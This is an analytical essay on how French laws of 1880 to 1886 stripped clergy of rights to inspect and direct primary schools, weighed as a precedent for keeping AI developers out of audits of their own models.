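# The removal of clergy from French school inspection in 1882 as a precedent for excluding AI developers from audits of their own models

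## Who oversaw French primary schools before 1882?

Between 1880 and 1886 France took away the clergy's legal rights to inspect, supervise and direct primary schools, and gave the work to elected local bodies and state inspectors. That decision may help to answer whether the maker of an AI model should have a say in the body that inspects it, but this depends largely on what rights the clergy had. To work out what they were, we need to read three laws and count the clergy's seats on the bodies that oversaw schools.

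A developer is a company that builds and trains an AI model, and a frontier model is one of the most capable in existence. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it cheats on a task. An audit is broader, because the auditor examines a developer's models or practices against a stated standard and gives a verdict. Evaluations may supply part of the evidence.

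Auditor independence means that the audited party has no power over the auditor's appointment, pay, scope or findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to define their own measures and criteria, since otherwise they might only confirm the ones a company had picked. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and anyone moving between industry and audit work, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. The proposals also call for freedom from both political and commercial influence. The French state's own school inspectors would have struggled to meet this standard because a government minister chose them.

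### Communes, congregations and recognised religions

France's smallest unit of government is the commune, a village or town with a mayor and a municipal council. Communes are grouped into cantons, cantons into arrondissements, and arrondissements into departments. *Supply and Demand* (1999), a study of religious schooling around Lyon, compares a department in size to an American county. A prefect ran each department for the central government, alongside an elected general council. For schooling, France was divided separately into academies, each headed by a rector.

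The Falloux law, officially the *Loi relative a l'enseignement du 15 mars 1850*, set the terms for primary schools. It is named after Alfred de Falloux, the Catholic royalist who brought the bill to parliament as minister of public instruction but fell ill and left office before the vote. The Assemblée nationale passed it by 399 votes to 237.

Article 17 recognised two kinds of school. Communes, departments or the state founded or maintained public schools, while individuals or associations founded and maintained private ones, which the law called *écoles libres* (free schools). The word "free" did not refer to fees. Macknight notes in *The Catholic nobility's commitment to écoles libres in France, 1850–1905* that a law of 1833 had called these schools private, and that the legislators of 1850 chose "free" to match the principle of freedom of teaching, for which Catholics had campaigned through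 the 1840s.

Many teachers in both public and private primary schools belonged to a congregation, a Catholic order of brothers or nuns, and a commune could staff its public school from one. In 1878, by Macknight's figures, nuns staffed 16,478 primary schools, of which 10,951, about two in three, were public. Some regions relied on the congregations much more than others. In the Loire, one of the two departments that *Supply and Demand* covers, congregations supplied 59 per cent of male teachers and 89 per cent of female teachers in 1876–77.

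The law gave the parish priest, or curé, the right to inspect schools but did not give it to brothers or nuns. The priest served under a bishop, while brothers and nuns served under the superiors of their orders.

The state recognised only a few religions. The Falloux law names the Catholic Church, two Protestant churches (the Reformed, which is Calvinist, and the Lutheran church of the Augsburg Confession) and Judaism. Governing councils called consistories represented the Protestants and the Jews. A priest, pastor or rabbi of a recognised religion was a *ministre du culte*, or minister of religion. Religion was also a school subject, and article 23 lists moral and religious instruction first, ahead of reading and writing. In that sense, *Supply and Demand* remarks, all French primary education was Catholic before 1881, whoever taught it.

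### The priest as inspector

Priests were inspecting village schools well before 1850. According to Condette's *The Inspection Staff in France in the Nineteenth Century (1802-1914)*, local authorities, parents and the priest for a long time hired, judged and dismissed the teachers of small schools. A royal ordinance of 1816 set up a committee in each canton to oversee primary teaching and required the mayor and the priest to inspect the local school regularly. In 1828 another ordinance created a committee for each arrondissement, chaired by the bishop or his delegate. A law of 1833 reduced the clergy's role for a while. It gave the chair to the prefect or his deputy, and in the commune it made the priest (or pastor) one member of a committee that also included the mayor and a few notables. In 1835 the state created its own specialists, the primary inspectors, at first one per department,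 and ordered them to visit every school once a year.

The Falloux law abolished most of these committees and reassigned their work. Article 18 ranked the inspectors general and "superior" inspectors highest, followed by the rectors and the academy inspectors who assisted them, and then the primary inspectors, one for each arrondissement under article 20. The lowest rank, which inspected only primary schools, consisted of the cantonal delegates, the mayor, and the priest, the pastor or the delegate of the Jewish consistory. A cantonal delegate was an unpaid local resident who watched over a canton's public and private schools and reported on them. The academic council, which governed schooling in each department, named the delegates for three years and could remove them. Article 42 mentions no qualification except residence, so a council could name a priest.

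Article 18 adds a restriction that applied only to the clergy. Ministers of religion could inspect only the schools reserved for their own religion or, in religiously mixed schools, only on behalf of the children who shared their faith. In the many communes where everyone was nominally Catholic, the restriction did not limit the priest.

Article 44 gave local authorities more than the power to inspect. It made the mayor and the priest, pastor or Jewish delegate responsible for the "surveillance" and "moral direction" of primary teaching in each school. In communes of 2,000 people or more, the academic council added one or more residents to this group. The clergy had special charge of religious teaching and could enter the school at any time. No article defines "moral direction", but it must cover more than the catechism, since Article 44 deals with religious teaching in a separate sentence.

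An introduction in *Loi du 15 mars 1850*, an annotated copy of the law, notes that local committees disappeared only in communes of fewer than 2,000 people, while Condette writes that they disappeared altogether. On either account, the priest of a small Catholic commune gained influence, because he became one of two people overseeing the school rather than one of several, as he had been under the law of 1833.

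The law did not specify what the priest could do with a bad report or to whom he should send it. A cantonal delegate, by contrast, had to send his reports to the academic council. In an emergency, a mayor could suspend a public teacher on the spot, provided he reported it to the rector within two days, and the rector could reprimand, suspend or dismiss teachers. The priest had none of these powers, and his formal influence was indirect. He and the mayor drew up the yearly list of children whom the public school would admit free, which the municipal council then approved and the prefect finalized (article 45). A minister of the candidate's own religion also had to sit on the seven-member board that examined would-be teachers (article 46).

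The priest was also in the village all week. Condette counts 297 primary inspectors in all of France in 1865. Even if each had made the yearly round required by the rules of 1835, a village teacher would have faced an inspector only one day a year, but could have faced the priest on any day. The legal text therefore probably understates the priest's hold over teachers.

### What inspectors could look at, and who chose the teachers

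The scope of an inspection depended on the kind of school. For public schools, article 21 left it to regulations that the national education council had debated. In private schools, inspectors could look into morality, hygiene and the healthiness of the premises, but they could check the teaching only for conflicts with morality, the constitution or the laws. On its face, the article did not let state inspectors assess how well a private school taught subjects such as arithmetic.

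A school head who refused even this limited inspection faced a fine of 100 to 1,000 francs, or 500 to 3,000 for a second refusal, and a court that convicted him twice in a year could close the school (article 22). Catholics had pressed hard for freedom from the state in their schools and got much of it, but parliament set the scope of inspection by statute, so an individual school could not bargain with its inspector over what he might see. This matters for the comparison with AI because audits of private companies raise the same problem of scope, and too narrow a scope can make an audit as useless as a friendly auditor can.

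Under article 31, the municipal council chose the teachers of the commune's public schools, either from a list of suitable candidates that the academic council had drawn up or from members of teaching congregations whom their superiors put forward. Consistories could likewise present candidates for non-Catholic posts. When a brother ran a public school, the superiors of his order, rather than he or the rector, appointed and dismissed any assistants who belonged to the order, and the commune paid these assistants (article 34).

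Qualifications were looser for the clergy too. A lay teacher normally needed a *brevet de capacité*, a teaching certificate, but could substitute a school-leaving degree or three years of supervised practice. A minister of religion could use that title instead (article 25), and a nun in a recognised teaching order could use a "letter of obedience" (article 49), the document by which her superior sent her to a post. Macknight writes that the law let monks as well as nuns open schools without a diploma, but these articles contain no separate exemption for brothers who were not priests. Without a certificate, such a brother would have needed one of the substitutes open to everybody.

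### How many seats the clergy held

Above the village level, councils oversaw primary schools. The Conseil supérieur, the national education council, advised the government minister on regulations, examinations and curricula, and on which books to allow in public schools and which to ban from private ones. It also heard final appeals in disciplinary cases. Below it, each department's academic council appointed the cantonal delegates, set school fees, and judged charges against public and private primary teachers, whom it could ban from the profession. The Assemblée nationale set the membership of both councils seat by seat in the law, so the clergy's share can be counted.

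| Council in 1850 | Members | Seats for the religions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National council (article 1) | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| Academic council, all recognised religions present (article 10) | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Academic council, Catholics only (article 10) | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Academic council of Paris (article 11) | 23 | 7 | 30% |

Seven seats on the national council were set aside for the religions. They went to four archbishops or bishops, a Reformed minister, a Lutheran minister and a member of the central Jewish consistory. On an ordinary academic council, the reserved seats went to the bishop or his delegate, a priest chosen by the bishop, a Protestant minister and a delegate of the Jewish consistory, each of the last two only in departments where his religion had a legal establishment. The number of clergymen may have been slightly lower than the number of reserved seats, since a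 consistory could include laymen, or it may have been higher, since the president of the Republic could fill one of the three national seats for private education with a priest.

The clergy therefore shared power but had no majority on any of these bodies. Most of the other seats went to officials, judges and professors. On the national council, a permanent section of eight members, all from education, prepared the council's business on the running of public schools. These eight served for life and were the only salaried members, whereas the bishops attended council meetings, which had to be held only four times a year.

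In a department with no Protestant church or consistory, the academic council had eleven members. The bishop had only two votes, but the general council elected four members, and if these local notables sided with him, they formed a majority of six that the rector, the prefect and the public prosecutor could not outvote. How often this happened would have varied by department, and it can't be determined from the text of the law.

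The bishops elected the four bishops on the national council, and the consistories elected their own representatives. The government could not veto either choice. On the academic councils, the bishop sat by right and named a second member, but the government minister chose the Protestant member. Under the definition of auditor independence given earlier, this counts as power over appointment, because the religions picked their own representatives on bodies that judged teachers, some of whom were brothers and nuns.

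### The laws of 1854 and 1867

Two later laws changed this arrangement before the republicans reformed it, and both strengthened the state while leaving the village priest's role unchanged. The *Loi du 14 juin 1854* replaced the 86 academies, one per department, with 16 large ones. It also gave the prefect the powers over primary schools that the Falloux law and a decree of 9 March 1852 had given the rector. These included the appointment of public teachers, which the decree had taken from the municipal councils, so the prefect now both appointed and dismissed them. An academy inspector in each department did the preparatory work under the prefect's authority.

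The same law transferred the academic council's primary-school business to a new departmental council chaired by the prefect. Its membership is easy to misread because article 5 lists only three members by office and adds the rest by citing numbered paragraphs of the Falloux law. Those paragraphs include the bishop, his priest, the Protestant minister and the Jewish delegate. The council again had 13 members, and the religions again held up to four of the seats. On the reformed academic councils, the government minister chose all seven outside members, who still included a bishop and two other clergymen.

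The Corps législatif's *Loi sur l'enseignement primaire* of 10 April 1867 extended the inspection of private schools. Article 17 placed private schools under the same inspection as public ones if they took a subsidy from the commune, the department or the state, or if they stood in for a public school where the commune had none. Inspectors could now judge the teaching in these schools, which article 21 of the Falloux law had prevented. The law also required communes with at least 500 inhabitants, down from 800, to keep a public school for girls unless the departmental council excused them.

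*Loi sur l'enseignement primaire*, an annotated copy of the 1867 law, describes the law as the start of the move to lay staff in public schools and as a moderating of the Falloux law's effects. The second description is fair, but the articles offer little support for the first. Article 2 extends to women assistants the old rule for men, under which the superiors of a religious order appointed and dismissed its members in public schools. This was a significant concession, since nuns taught in so many girls' schools. Neither law amended the clergy's rights in articles 18 and 44, and priests could enter public schools whenever they liked until the law of 28 March 1882 ended that right.

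## What did the laws of 1880 to 1886 take from the clergy, and who received it?

Parliament excluded the clergy from overseeing schools through three laws passed over nearly seven years. In 1880 the bishops lost their reserved seats on the national education council. On 28 March 1882 village priests lost the right to inspect schools, and in 1886 bishops lost their seats on the departmental councils that judged primary teachers. Parliament gave some of the clergy's powers to elected bodies, some to state officials and some to public schoolteachers, and it let others lapse.

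### The national council of 1880

Jules Ferry, then minister of public instruction, signed the *Loi du 27 février 1880 relative au conseil supérieur de l'instruction publique*. The Falloux law had set up a national council of 28 members, seven of whom represented religions. The groups listed in Article 1 of the new law add up to 59 members.

| Members of the national council from 1880 | Seats | Who chose them |
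|---|---|---|
| Education minister, presiding | 1 | Sat by right of office |
| Serving or former officials, inspectors and professors of public education | 9 | President of the Republic, on the education minister's proposal |
| Members of the Institut, the body of France's learned academies | 5 | The Institut |
| Professors of theology, one Catholic and one Protestant | 2 | Teachers in the theology faculties |
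| Other professors and delegates from faculties and specialist colleges | 22 | Their colleagues |
| Secondary teachers | 10 | Their colleagues |
| Members from primary education | 6 | Mainly inspectors and heads of teacher-training colleges |
| Members from private education | 4 | President of the Republic, on the education minister's proposal |

The four bishops, two Protestant ministers and the Jewish representative lost their places on the council. So did three judges of the Cour de cassation, the highest ordinary court, and three members of the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser. Since the judges went too, the clergy's removal looks like part of a wider decision to reserve the council for people who worked in education or scholarship. This gave the council expertise but tied it more closely to the state's schools, because the people who ran and taught in those schools now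 advised on their rules and heard their disciplinary appeals.

Religion kept a small presence, though Judaism had no seat. The Catholic theology professor would normally have been a priest, but fellow professors rather than the bishops chose him.

Private education went from three seats on the council to four, but its share of the seats fell from 11 to 7 per cent, and the government still chose private education's representatives. Private teachers gained one protection. Under article 7, the council needed a two-thirds vote to uphold a ban on teaching, whether the teacher was public or private. With all 59 members voting, 20 could block a ban, so the four private members and the two theologians would have needed 14 others to vote with them.

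A permanent section of 15 members did much of the council's work. It consisted of the nine presidential appointees and six elected members whom the education minister selected. The section studied curricula and regulations before the full council saw them, and it advised on which books to ban from public schools. Its members served renewable four-year terms, whereas their predecessors of 1850 had served for life. The full council had to meet only twice a year, so the members chosen by the government probably had more influence than the large number of elected members suggests.

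The same law rebuilt the academic councils. Under the 1854 arrangement, the education minister had chosen a bishop and two other clergymen for each council. From 1880 the only clergymen likely to sit were the dean and one elected professor from the theology faculty, in academies that had such a faculty. By this time the academic councils dealt with secondary and higher education, so the change made little difference to village schools. The new national council mattered more to primary teachers. It advised on the rules for supervising private schools, and a primary teacher whom his department had banned for life could appeal to it. A teaching brother in that position would have found four bishops on the council of 1850 but none on the council of 1880, unless the government had given a bishop one of the private seats.

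### Article 3 of the law of 1882

Ferry also signed the *Loi sur l'enseignement primaire obligatoire du 28 mars 1882*, better known for making schooling compulsory between the ages of six and thirteen. Article 3 repealed the parts of articles 18 and 44 of the Falloux law that gave ministers of religion a right "d'inspection, de surveillance et de direction". The repeal covered public and private primary schools and the *salles d'asile*, the nursery schools of the period. Neither law defines these three terms, but the repealed articles show roughly what each meant.

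The priest's power to inspect schools came from article 18, which listed him with the state's inspectors. An inspector visited a school, checked what the law allowed him to check, and formed a judgement.

Surveillance comes from article 44 and is closer to keeping watch, with no timetable. Cartailhac's *Devoirs et droits des délégués cantonaux* (1883), a guide for cantonal delegates, who had their own duty of surveillance, suggests how broadly officials interpreted the word. It told delegates to watch over teachers' morals, give them "fatherly" reprimands if necessary, and report anything in their private lives that might damage their standing. These instructions concerned delegates, but a priest watching the same teacher probably understood his own duty at least as broadly.

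The term "direction" also comes from article 44, where the full phrase is "moral direction". This was a power to steer the school, presumably by influencing what it taught children about right and wrong, but not to hire or dismiss the teacher. The priest shared this power with the mayor and had no obvious legal way to prevail if they disagreed.

The law of 1882 also removed religious lessons from public schools. Priests had been specially charged with overseeing these lessons, which were much of what they were there to inspect. Article 1 replaced moral and religious instruction with moral and civic instruction. Article 2 closed public schools for one day a week besides Sunday so that parents could, if they wished, arrange religious teaching for their children outside the school buildings.

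Religious teaching became optional in private schools, and the priest lost his legal right to enter them too. The head of a Catholic private school could still legally invite him in, so the practical change in those schools was probably small, though he now came as a guest with no official standing.

Article 3 of the 1882 law also ended the consistories' right to put forward Protestant and Jewish candidates for public teaching posts. On paper, the superiors of Catholic congregations kept the same right, because the article did not change the passage of the Falloux law that granted it.

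Clergy also kept a legal role in Paris after 1882. Under article 43 of the *Loi du 15 mars 1850*, a parish priest and a second clergyman, both chosen by the archbishop, joined the monthly meetings of the cantonal delegates in each district of the city. Ministers of the other recognised religions attended with a vote if local schools had pupils of their faith. Article 3 of the 1882 law does not mention these meetings, and the clergy's places in them kept their legal basis until the Goblet law, officially the *Loi du 30 octobre 1886 sur l'organisation de l'enseignement primaire*, which René Goblet signed as minister of both education and religions. That law repealed the whole of the first two parts of the 1850 Falloux law, including the passage on congregations. Its article 53 has the Paris delegates meet under the mayor of the district or his deputy, without clergy.

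### Who watched the schools after the priest?

Parliament removed the priest from the list of school inspectors without replacing him, and everyone else on the list stayed. In a small Catholic commune, the mayor and the priest had been the only local authorities over the school, so from 1882 the mayor was the only one.

The cantonal delegates stayed too. Émile Cartailhac, a prehistorian and a delegate in Toulouse, compiled the guide of 1883 because he and his colleagues found the official booklet inadequate. By his account, a delegate visited schools at least once a month and had the same rights of surveillance as any other inspector, but could not give orders. If a head refused inspection, the delegate drew up a formal report, which a court had to accept unless someone proved it a forgery. If he found a banned book, he seized it and sent it to the prefect or the rector.

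The authorities gave delegates a questionnaire. Some of its questions needed no expertise, such as whether the classroom was clean and well lit, or whether the benches were suitable. Others concerned the teaching, including whether pupils read with understanding and which parts of the instruction were strongest or weakest. Another was whether the teacher's conduct was beyond reproach. Under a ministerial circular of 1854, which Cartailhac still treated as valid, delegates were not expected to judge the merits of rival teaching methods, and they could even leave the questioning of pupils to the teacher. This would have spared amateur delegates some embarrassment, but it let teachers run the test during their own inspection.

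Cartailhac lists only one bar on becoming a delegate, a decree of 29 July 1850 that excluded anyone who ran or taught in a public or private primary school. France had therefore kept working schoolteachers out of this inspecting role for more than thirty years before it removed the priests. The decree may be a clearer precedent than the law of 1882 for a rule against inspecting one's own trade.

The decree did not bar priests from serving as delegates, and until 1886 the departmental councils that appointed them still included the bishop and a priest of his choosing. A priest who lost his right of inspection in March 1882 could therefore legally have returned as a delegate. The prefects who chaired the councils had little reason to encourage this, and it may have been rare. Article 65 of the Goblet law ended every existing appointment by ordering a complete renewal of the delegates within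 two months of the formation of the new departmental councils.

Article 57 of the Goblet law also applied to delegates and members of the municipal school commissions the disqualifications in articles 32, 33 and 34 of the law of 5 April 1884 on the organisation of communes. Article 57 does not name priests or teachers. Whether a priest could still serve after 1886 therefore depends on whether the 1884 disqualifications covered priests and, if so, whether they applied everywhere or only where he held his post.

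### The municipal school commission

The only new local body of 1882 was the municipal school commission, which Article 5 of that year's law created in every commune to monitor and encourage attendance. The mayor chaired it. The academy inspector, the state's senior education official in the department, chose a cantonal delegate to sit on it. The municipal council could also name members, up to a third of the council's own size. The primary inspector belonged by right to every commission in his district.

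The commission spent its time on parents. It helped the mayor list all the children of school age and considered the reasons for each absence. The law accepted illness, a death in the family, and accidental obstacles to travel, and the commission could judge other reasons case by case. If a child missed at least half a day four times in a month without a good reason, the commission summoned the father to the town hall and explained his duty to him. After a second offence within a year, it had his name posted on the town hall door for two weeks or a month, and after a third it had to complain to the justice of the peace. It could also excuse a child from school for up to three months a year, but needed the primary inspector's approval for anything longer than two weeks.

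This system also covered private schools. If a private head failed to keep the attendance register or send in the monthly extract, the commission could only report him. The departmental council could then suspend him for up to a month, or up to three months if he did it again in the same school year.

The Goblet law fixed these limits more firmly. Article 58 forbade the commission from ever taking part in assessing the subjects or methods of teaching. The commission also had to send a copy of its decisions to the primary inspector within three days, and under article 59 he or the parents could appeal against them to the departmental council. Parliament seems to have expected some communes to stall. Under article 54, if the municipal council refused to name its members of the commission, the prefect could name them himself. If a commission twice failed to gather a majority of its members,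 the mayor, the primary inspector and the cantonal delegate could act without one, provided all three were present.

Article 58 binds only the commission, so it did not bar other laymen from inspecting teaching. The mayor and the cantonal delegates remained inspectors in their own right under article 9, and the delegates' questionnaire included questions about lessons. But the professionals controlled the consequences of inspection. The academy inspector could reprimand a public teacher, suspend him during an inquiry, or propose his dismissal to the prefect. He could also end a trainee's appointment, once the primary inspector had given a reasoned opinion. A mayor or delegate could only report what he had seen. The Goblet law had repealed the article that let the mayor suspend a public teacher in an emergency.

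### The departmental council of 1886

The clergy kept their seats longest on the departmental council, where the *Loi du 14 juin 1854* had given the religions up to four of the 13 seats. The law of 1880 reorganised only the national and academic councils, and article 3 of the law of 1882 dealt only with rights inside the schools and the presentation of teachers, so neither removed the bishop. The law of 1882 also gave the council more duties, including punishing private heads over attendance registers and making the final decision in disputes over which public school a child should attend. That law ended priests' right to enter the schools, but for four years bishops still had a legal right to help apply it.

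Article 44 of the Goblet law replaced this body with a council of 14:

- the prefect, who presided and had the casting vote
- the academy inspector, as vice-president
- four members of the department's elected general council, chosen by their colleagues
- the heads of the two teacher-training colleges, one for men and one for women
- two male and two female teachers, elected by the department's tenured public teachers
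- two primary inspectors, chosen by the education minister

No religion now had a seat by right. Public teachers held four of the 14 seats (29 per cent), nearly the same share as the religions had held at their strongest (four of 13, or 31 per cent). In the Seine, the department that included Paris, article 46 gave elected teachers 14 of the council's 30 seats.

The council gave its opinion before the prefect dismissed a public teacher, and it could itself ban one from the profession for up to five years or for life. Public teachers elected by their colleagues therefore helped to judge other public teachers. Only heads of larger schools, heads of schools attached to a training college, and retired teachers could stand, which may have kept out the most junior candidates but hardly made the rest neutral. The law that removed the clergy from the council also seated one of the groups whose conduct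 the council judged, so parliament can't have been following a general rule that regulated parties must stay out. This makes the laws an awkward precedent for excluding AI developers from audits of their own models.

Ten of the 14 members were on the public payroll: the prefect, the three inspectors, the two college heads and the four teachers, though some of the teachers could be retired.

 Either way, people from the state's schools and administration had a comfortable majority whenever the council dealt with a private school.

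Parliament gave private education some protection. When the council heard a dispute or disciplinary case from private education, two private teachers joined it, one lay and one from a congregation, though they held only two of the 16 seats. Each was elected by colleagues of the same kind, whereas the education minister had picked their counterparts in the academic councils of 1880. A teaching brother or nun could therefore help decide these cases under the same law that ordered public schools to hand all their teaching to lay staff.

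Article 49 let the council call in teachers or anyone else whose experience might be useful, but they could not vote. A council could have consulted a priest or the head of a congregation's school on this basis.

### How the law of 1886 handled private schools

Article 50 of the Goblet law allowed the council to give a third of its members the right to enter any primary school in the department. Some of those members could be public teachers, whose own schools might compete with private schools for pupils, so Article 9 forbade public teachers on the council to inspect private schools. But they could still vote when the council judged a private teacher or ruled on an objection to the opening of a private school.

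Inspection of private schools stayed almost as narrow as in 1850, except that inspectors could now also check whether a school met its duties under the law of 1882. Article 35 left the heads of private schools free to choose methods, curricula and books, apart from books that the national council had banned. The Goblet law even narrowed inspection in one respect, by repealing the law of 1867, which had opened subsidised private schools to the same inspection as public ones.

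Article 9 also placed girls' classes run by religious orders, including enclosed orders, under the ordinary inspecting authorities. The education minister appointed women to inspect the boarders' quarters.

The head of a private school who refused inspection faced a fine of 50 to 500 francs under article 42, and 100 to 1,000 francs for a repeat offence. These fines were lower than under the Falloux law of 1850, but the court now had to close the school after two convictions within a year, whereas the 1850 law had only allowed it to. A wealthy school could therefore no longer hope to keep refusing inspection and paying the fines.

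### Powers before and after

The "before" column gives the position under the laws of 1850 to 1867, and the last column gives the year the clergy's role ended.

| Power | Before | After the Goblet law | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising on national rules and hearing final appeals | National council with 7 of 28 seats for the religions | National council with 2 of 59 seats for theology professors | 1880 |
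| Inspecting primary schools | State inspectors, cantonal delegates, mayor and clergy | State inspectors, cantonal delegates, mayor and some members of the departmental council | 1882 |
| Day-to-day surveillance | Mayor and clergy, with residents in larger communes; cantonal delegates | Cantonal delegates, with the mayor as an inspector | 1882 |
| Moral direction of the school | Mayor and clergy, with residents in larger communes | Nobody under that name | 1882 |
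| Overseeing religious lessons in public schools | Clergy | Nobody, since the lessons moved outside the school | 1882 |
| Appointing cantonal delegates | Council with up to 4 of 13 seats for the religions | Departmental council with no seats for the religions | 1886 |
| Banning teachers from the profession | Council with up to 4 of 13 seats for the religions | Departmental council, joined by two private teachers in private cases | 1886 |
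| Enforcing attendance | Nobody, since schooling was voluntary | Municipal school commission | New in 1882 |

The clergy also lost an influence over teachers that the table omits because it was never a power of inspection. A village teacher might also work for the church, for instance by singing at services, which gave the priest some say over part of his working life. Article 25 of the Goblet law forbade public teachers to hold any post in religious services, paid or unpaid. Parliament postponed this ban until it had passed a law on teachers' salaries, presumably because some teachers could not yet afford to lose their church pay.

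## Why were the clergy removed, and what did opponents reply?

Jules Ferry and his allies defended removing the clergy on four grounds: the state's authority over its own schools, freedom of conscience, the competence of education council members, and the Church's hostility to the Republic. They relied much less on conflict of interest, the idea that people should not inspect work in which they have a stake. A rule against AI developers auditing their own models rests on that idea, so it matters who used it in the French debates, and against whom.

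The law of 28 March 1882 passed fifteen months after the Chamber of Deputies debated it in December 1880. The Sénat's official history, *Loi du 28 mars 1882 sur l'enseignement primaire obligatoire*, gives the dates. The bill reached the Senate on 21 January 1881, and Charles Hippolyte Ribière delivered his first report on it for the senators on 21 May. After ten sittings in June and July, the Senate passed an amended version, which the deputies then amended again. Ribière reported a second time on 6 March 1882, and the bill passed after eight more sittings. Between the two rounds of sittings, an election for part of the Senate had given the left a safer majority, and the official history credits this for the final vote. The opponents lost because they had fewer seats, so their defeat is weak evidence about the quality of their arguments.

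### The state's authority over its schools

Ferry put his case to the Chamber on 23 December 1880, in a speech that the Assemblée nationale's *120 ans de la loi du 9 décembre 1905* reprints in part. He said that the Revolution of 1789 had secularised every institution, even the family, since marriage had become a civil contract independent of religious law, and that public schools were bound to follow sooner or later. Jolibert (1995) recounts in *L'idée de laïcité chez Jules Ferry* that he repeated the argument to the Senate in 1881, calling public instruction the first of the public services.

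A practical grievance lay behind the principle. Jolibert quotes the rector of Dijon, who complained in 1859 that teaching brothers and nuns would obey only their religious superiors, and that the humblest country priest had more authority over them than the head of the state's education system. Jolibert sees *laïcité*, the exclusion of religion from public institutions, as first of all a way for the Republic to regain control of education.

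The state could decide who inspected the schools it owned, but priests also lost the right to inspect private schools. To justify that, Ferry needed the broader claim that inspection is a public power, which only the state can confer.

### Conscience

Ferdinand Buisson, the ministry's director of primary education, explained the law in an article, "Laïcité", written about a year after it took effect. The École alsacienne, a Paris school, has republished part of it. Buisson wrote that public schools now admitted pupils of every religion, but no religion's representatives had authority or even access there. Teachers also gained some freedom. He quoted the minister's assurance to parliament that the only real change was that teachers would no longer have to drill children in the catechism and Bible history. They could still do so voluntarily outside class.

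Ferry distinguished confessional neutrality, which meant taking no side for or against any religion, from philosophical neutrality, which would have meant taking no side on moral questions either. The law required only confessional neutrality. Buisson thought it absurd to ask a teacher to be neutral between good and evil. But Catholics and republicans disagreed about where morality ended and religion began, as the civics manuals soon showed.

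Freedom of conscience is a stronger reason for moving the catechism out of school than for ending the priest's right to inspect. But once the religious lessons had gone, a priest could only have been inspecting the rest of the teaching, and a Protestant or unbelieving teacher had good reason to resent that.

### Two meanings of competence

Buisson also quoted the minister as saying that the law merely settled a "question de compétence". Here "compétence" meant jurisdiction, though it can also mean expertise. Buisson himself argued that the teacher belonged in the school, the priest in the church and the mayor in the town hall. He added that nobody could call himself banished from a place where he had no business. This describes the law rather poorly, since the mayor kept his right to inspect the school.

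Expertise mattered more on the national education council, where the *Loi du 27 février 1880 relative au conseil supérieur de l'instruction publique* had replaced the bishops with people from education and scholarship. According to *Qui a écrit les programmes scolaires de 1882* (2005), the council's permanent section drafted the new school syllabuses over thirteen sittings in June 1882. A commission of twenty members then examined the draft, and the full council adopted it on 22 and 24 July. Ferry signed it three days later. If the bishops had kept their seats, they would have voted on how public schools taught morality.

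The council had some independence from the minister. In 1881 Jules Simon, a republican senator and former prime minister, had proposed adding "duties towards God" to the law, and Ferry had refused. The council put them into the syllabus anyway, and Ferry let them stay. The notes to the École alsacienne text attribute his tolerance to political realism, since most teachers still held to a philosophy that included God and the soul.

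Applied to AI audits, the argument from expertise would support including developers. Bishops were kept off the council because they were not educators, whereas nobody knows more about a frontier model than the company that built it.

### Distrust of the Church

Many republicans saw the clergy as allies of the monarchists, who in the 1870s still hoped to restore a king. On 4 May 1877 Léon Gambetta, the republican leader, told the Chamber that clericalism was the enemy, a phrase he borrowed from his friend Peyrat. He meant the clergy's political power rather than Catholic belief. Under the Concordat, Napoleon's agreement with the pope, the state paid priests and bishops. Gambetta argued that this made bishops state officials, so their quarrels committed the government too. He was willing to keep the Concordat as long as it bound both sides.

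In December 1880 Ferry applied this distrust to inspection. He said it mattered to the Republic that ministers of religion should neither direct nor inspect schools, because an "abyss" lay between their opinions and "ours" on the foundations of society.

This argument is about opinions. It would have excluded a priest who had no stake in a school but allowed a schoolmaster to inspect his own classroom if he was a sound republican. Applied to AI, it would exclude a company for opposing regulation rather than for having built the model. The argument also does not fit everyone the law removed. Pastors and rabbis lost their inspection rights along with priests, although Protestants were prominent among the supporters of secular schools, so Ferry had to rely on his other grounds for removing them.

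### Did anyone argue from conflict of interest?

In the words that Buisson quoted, the closest Ferry came to arguing for separating those who teach from those who judge the teaching was to say that leaving religious and secular teaching in "the same hands" had the gravest drawbacks. But he was talking about dividing the teaching itself between two people.

Universities offer a better example. A law of 1875 let professors from Catholic universities join state professors on the "mixed juries" that examined the Catholic universities' students for degrees. The Catholic universities were therefore helping to judge their own results, much as a developer would if it sat on the panel auditing its model. Parliament abolished the juries in March 1880. Even some of Ferry's critics accepted the change, including Simon in his 1883 polemic *Dieu, patrie, liberté*. He did so to defend the independence of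 the civil power, meaning that the state should control its own degrees. He did not object that Catholic professors were biased towards their students, and the reform left state professors examining their own students.

When Ferry told the Chamber why priests should not inspect schools, he did not argue that they were judging their own side's schools. Buisson did not use this argument either when he explained the law to teachers. Somebody may well have made it during the debates, which took eighteen sittings in the Senate alone.

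### What the opponents said

Some opponents were neither royalists nor bishops. Simon wrote that about thirty members of parliament, including himself, had broken with their political friends over the higher-education law of 1880 to defend liberty, not any church. He accused the majority of caring only about "the rights of the State" and its moral unity, and of fearing diversity of belief. He argued that a state that imposed neutrality on its schools would end up imposing it on itself, and he called this indifference to religion and philosophy more degrading than nihilism. This was partly rhetoric, but he had noticed an important problem. A government that wants moral unity has a motive to use its schools to promote it, which makes it a poor judge of whether they are neutral.

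Charles-Émile Freppel, bishop of Angers and a deputy, told the Chamber that state-run education was useless and tended towards state socialism. On 31 March 1882, three days after the law, 56 deputies signed a protest he had drafted. They reserved the right to repeal the law later and promised to help parents whose children were taught things that offended their faith.

Parents had a strong case for keeping the priest as an inspector. The law obliged a father to have his children educated, and a poor family in a village with only a public school had little choice about where. The same law removed the only person who could enter that school at any hour and did not owe his post to the school authorities or the voters. Supporters of the law could reply that parents had not chosen the priest either, and that he answered to his bishop. Still, in a devout village he probably heard more of what parents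 thought than an inspector who came once a year.

The bishops tried to get parents to take over the priest's job of overseeing schools. In June 1882 the archbishop of Tours issued a pastoral letter on "the school without God", in which he told Catholic parents what to do and what to watch over. The Archives d'Indre-et-Loire's *Vers la laïcité (1880-1905)* (2017) reproduces the letter for use in schools. The archbishop also doubted that the law would last, because the century was troubled and voters replaced legislators so often, but it did last.

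Owners of private schools could object that the state, their competitor, would judge them. This objection is hard to answer on discipline, because the departmental council of 1886 had a public majority. It is less convincing on inspection, because inspection of private schools remained narrow in scope.

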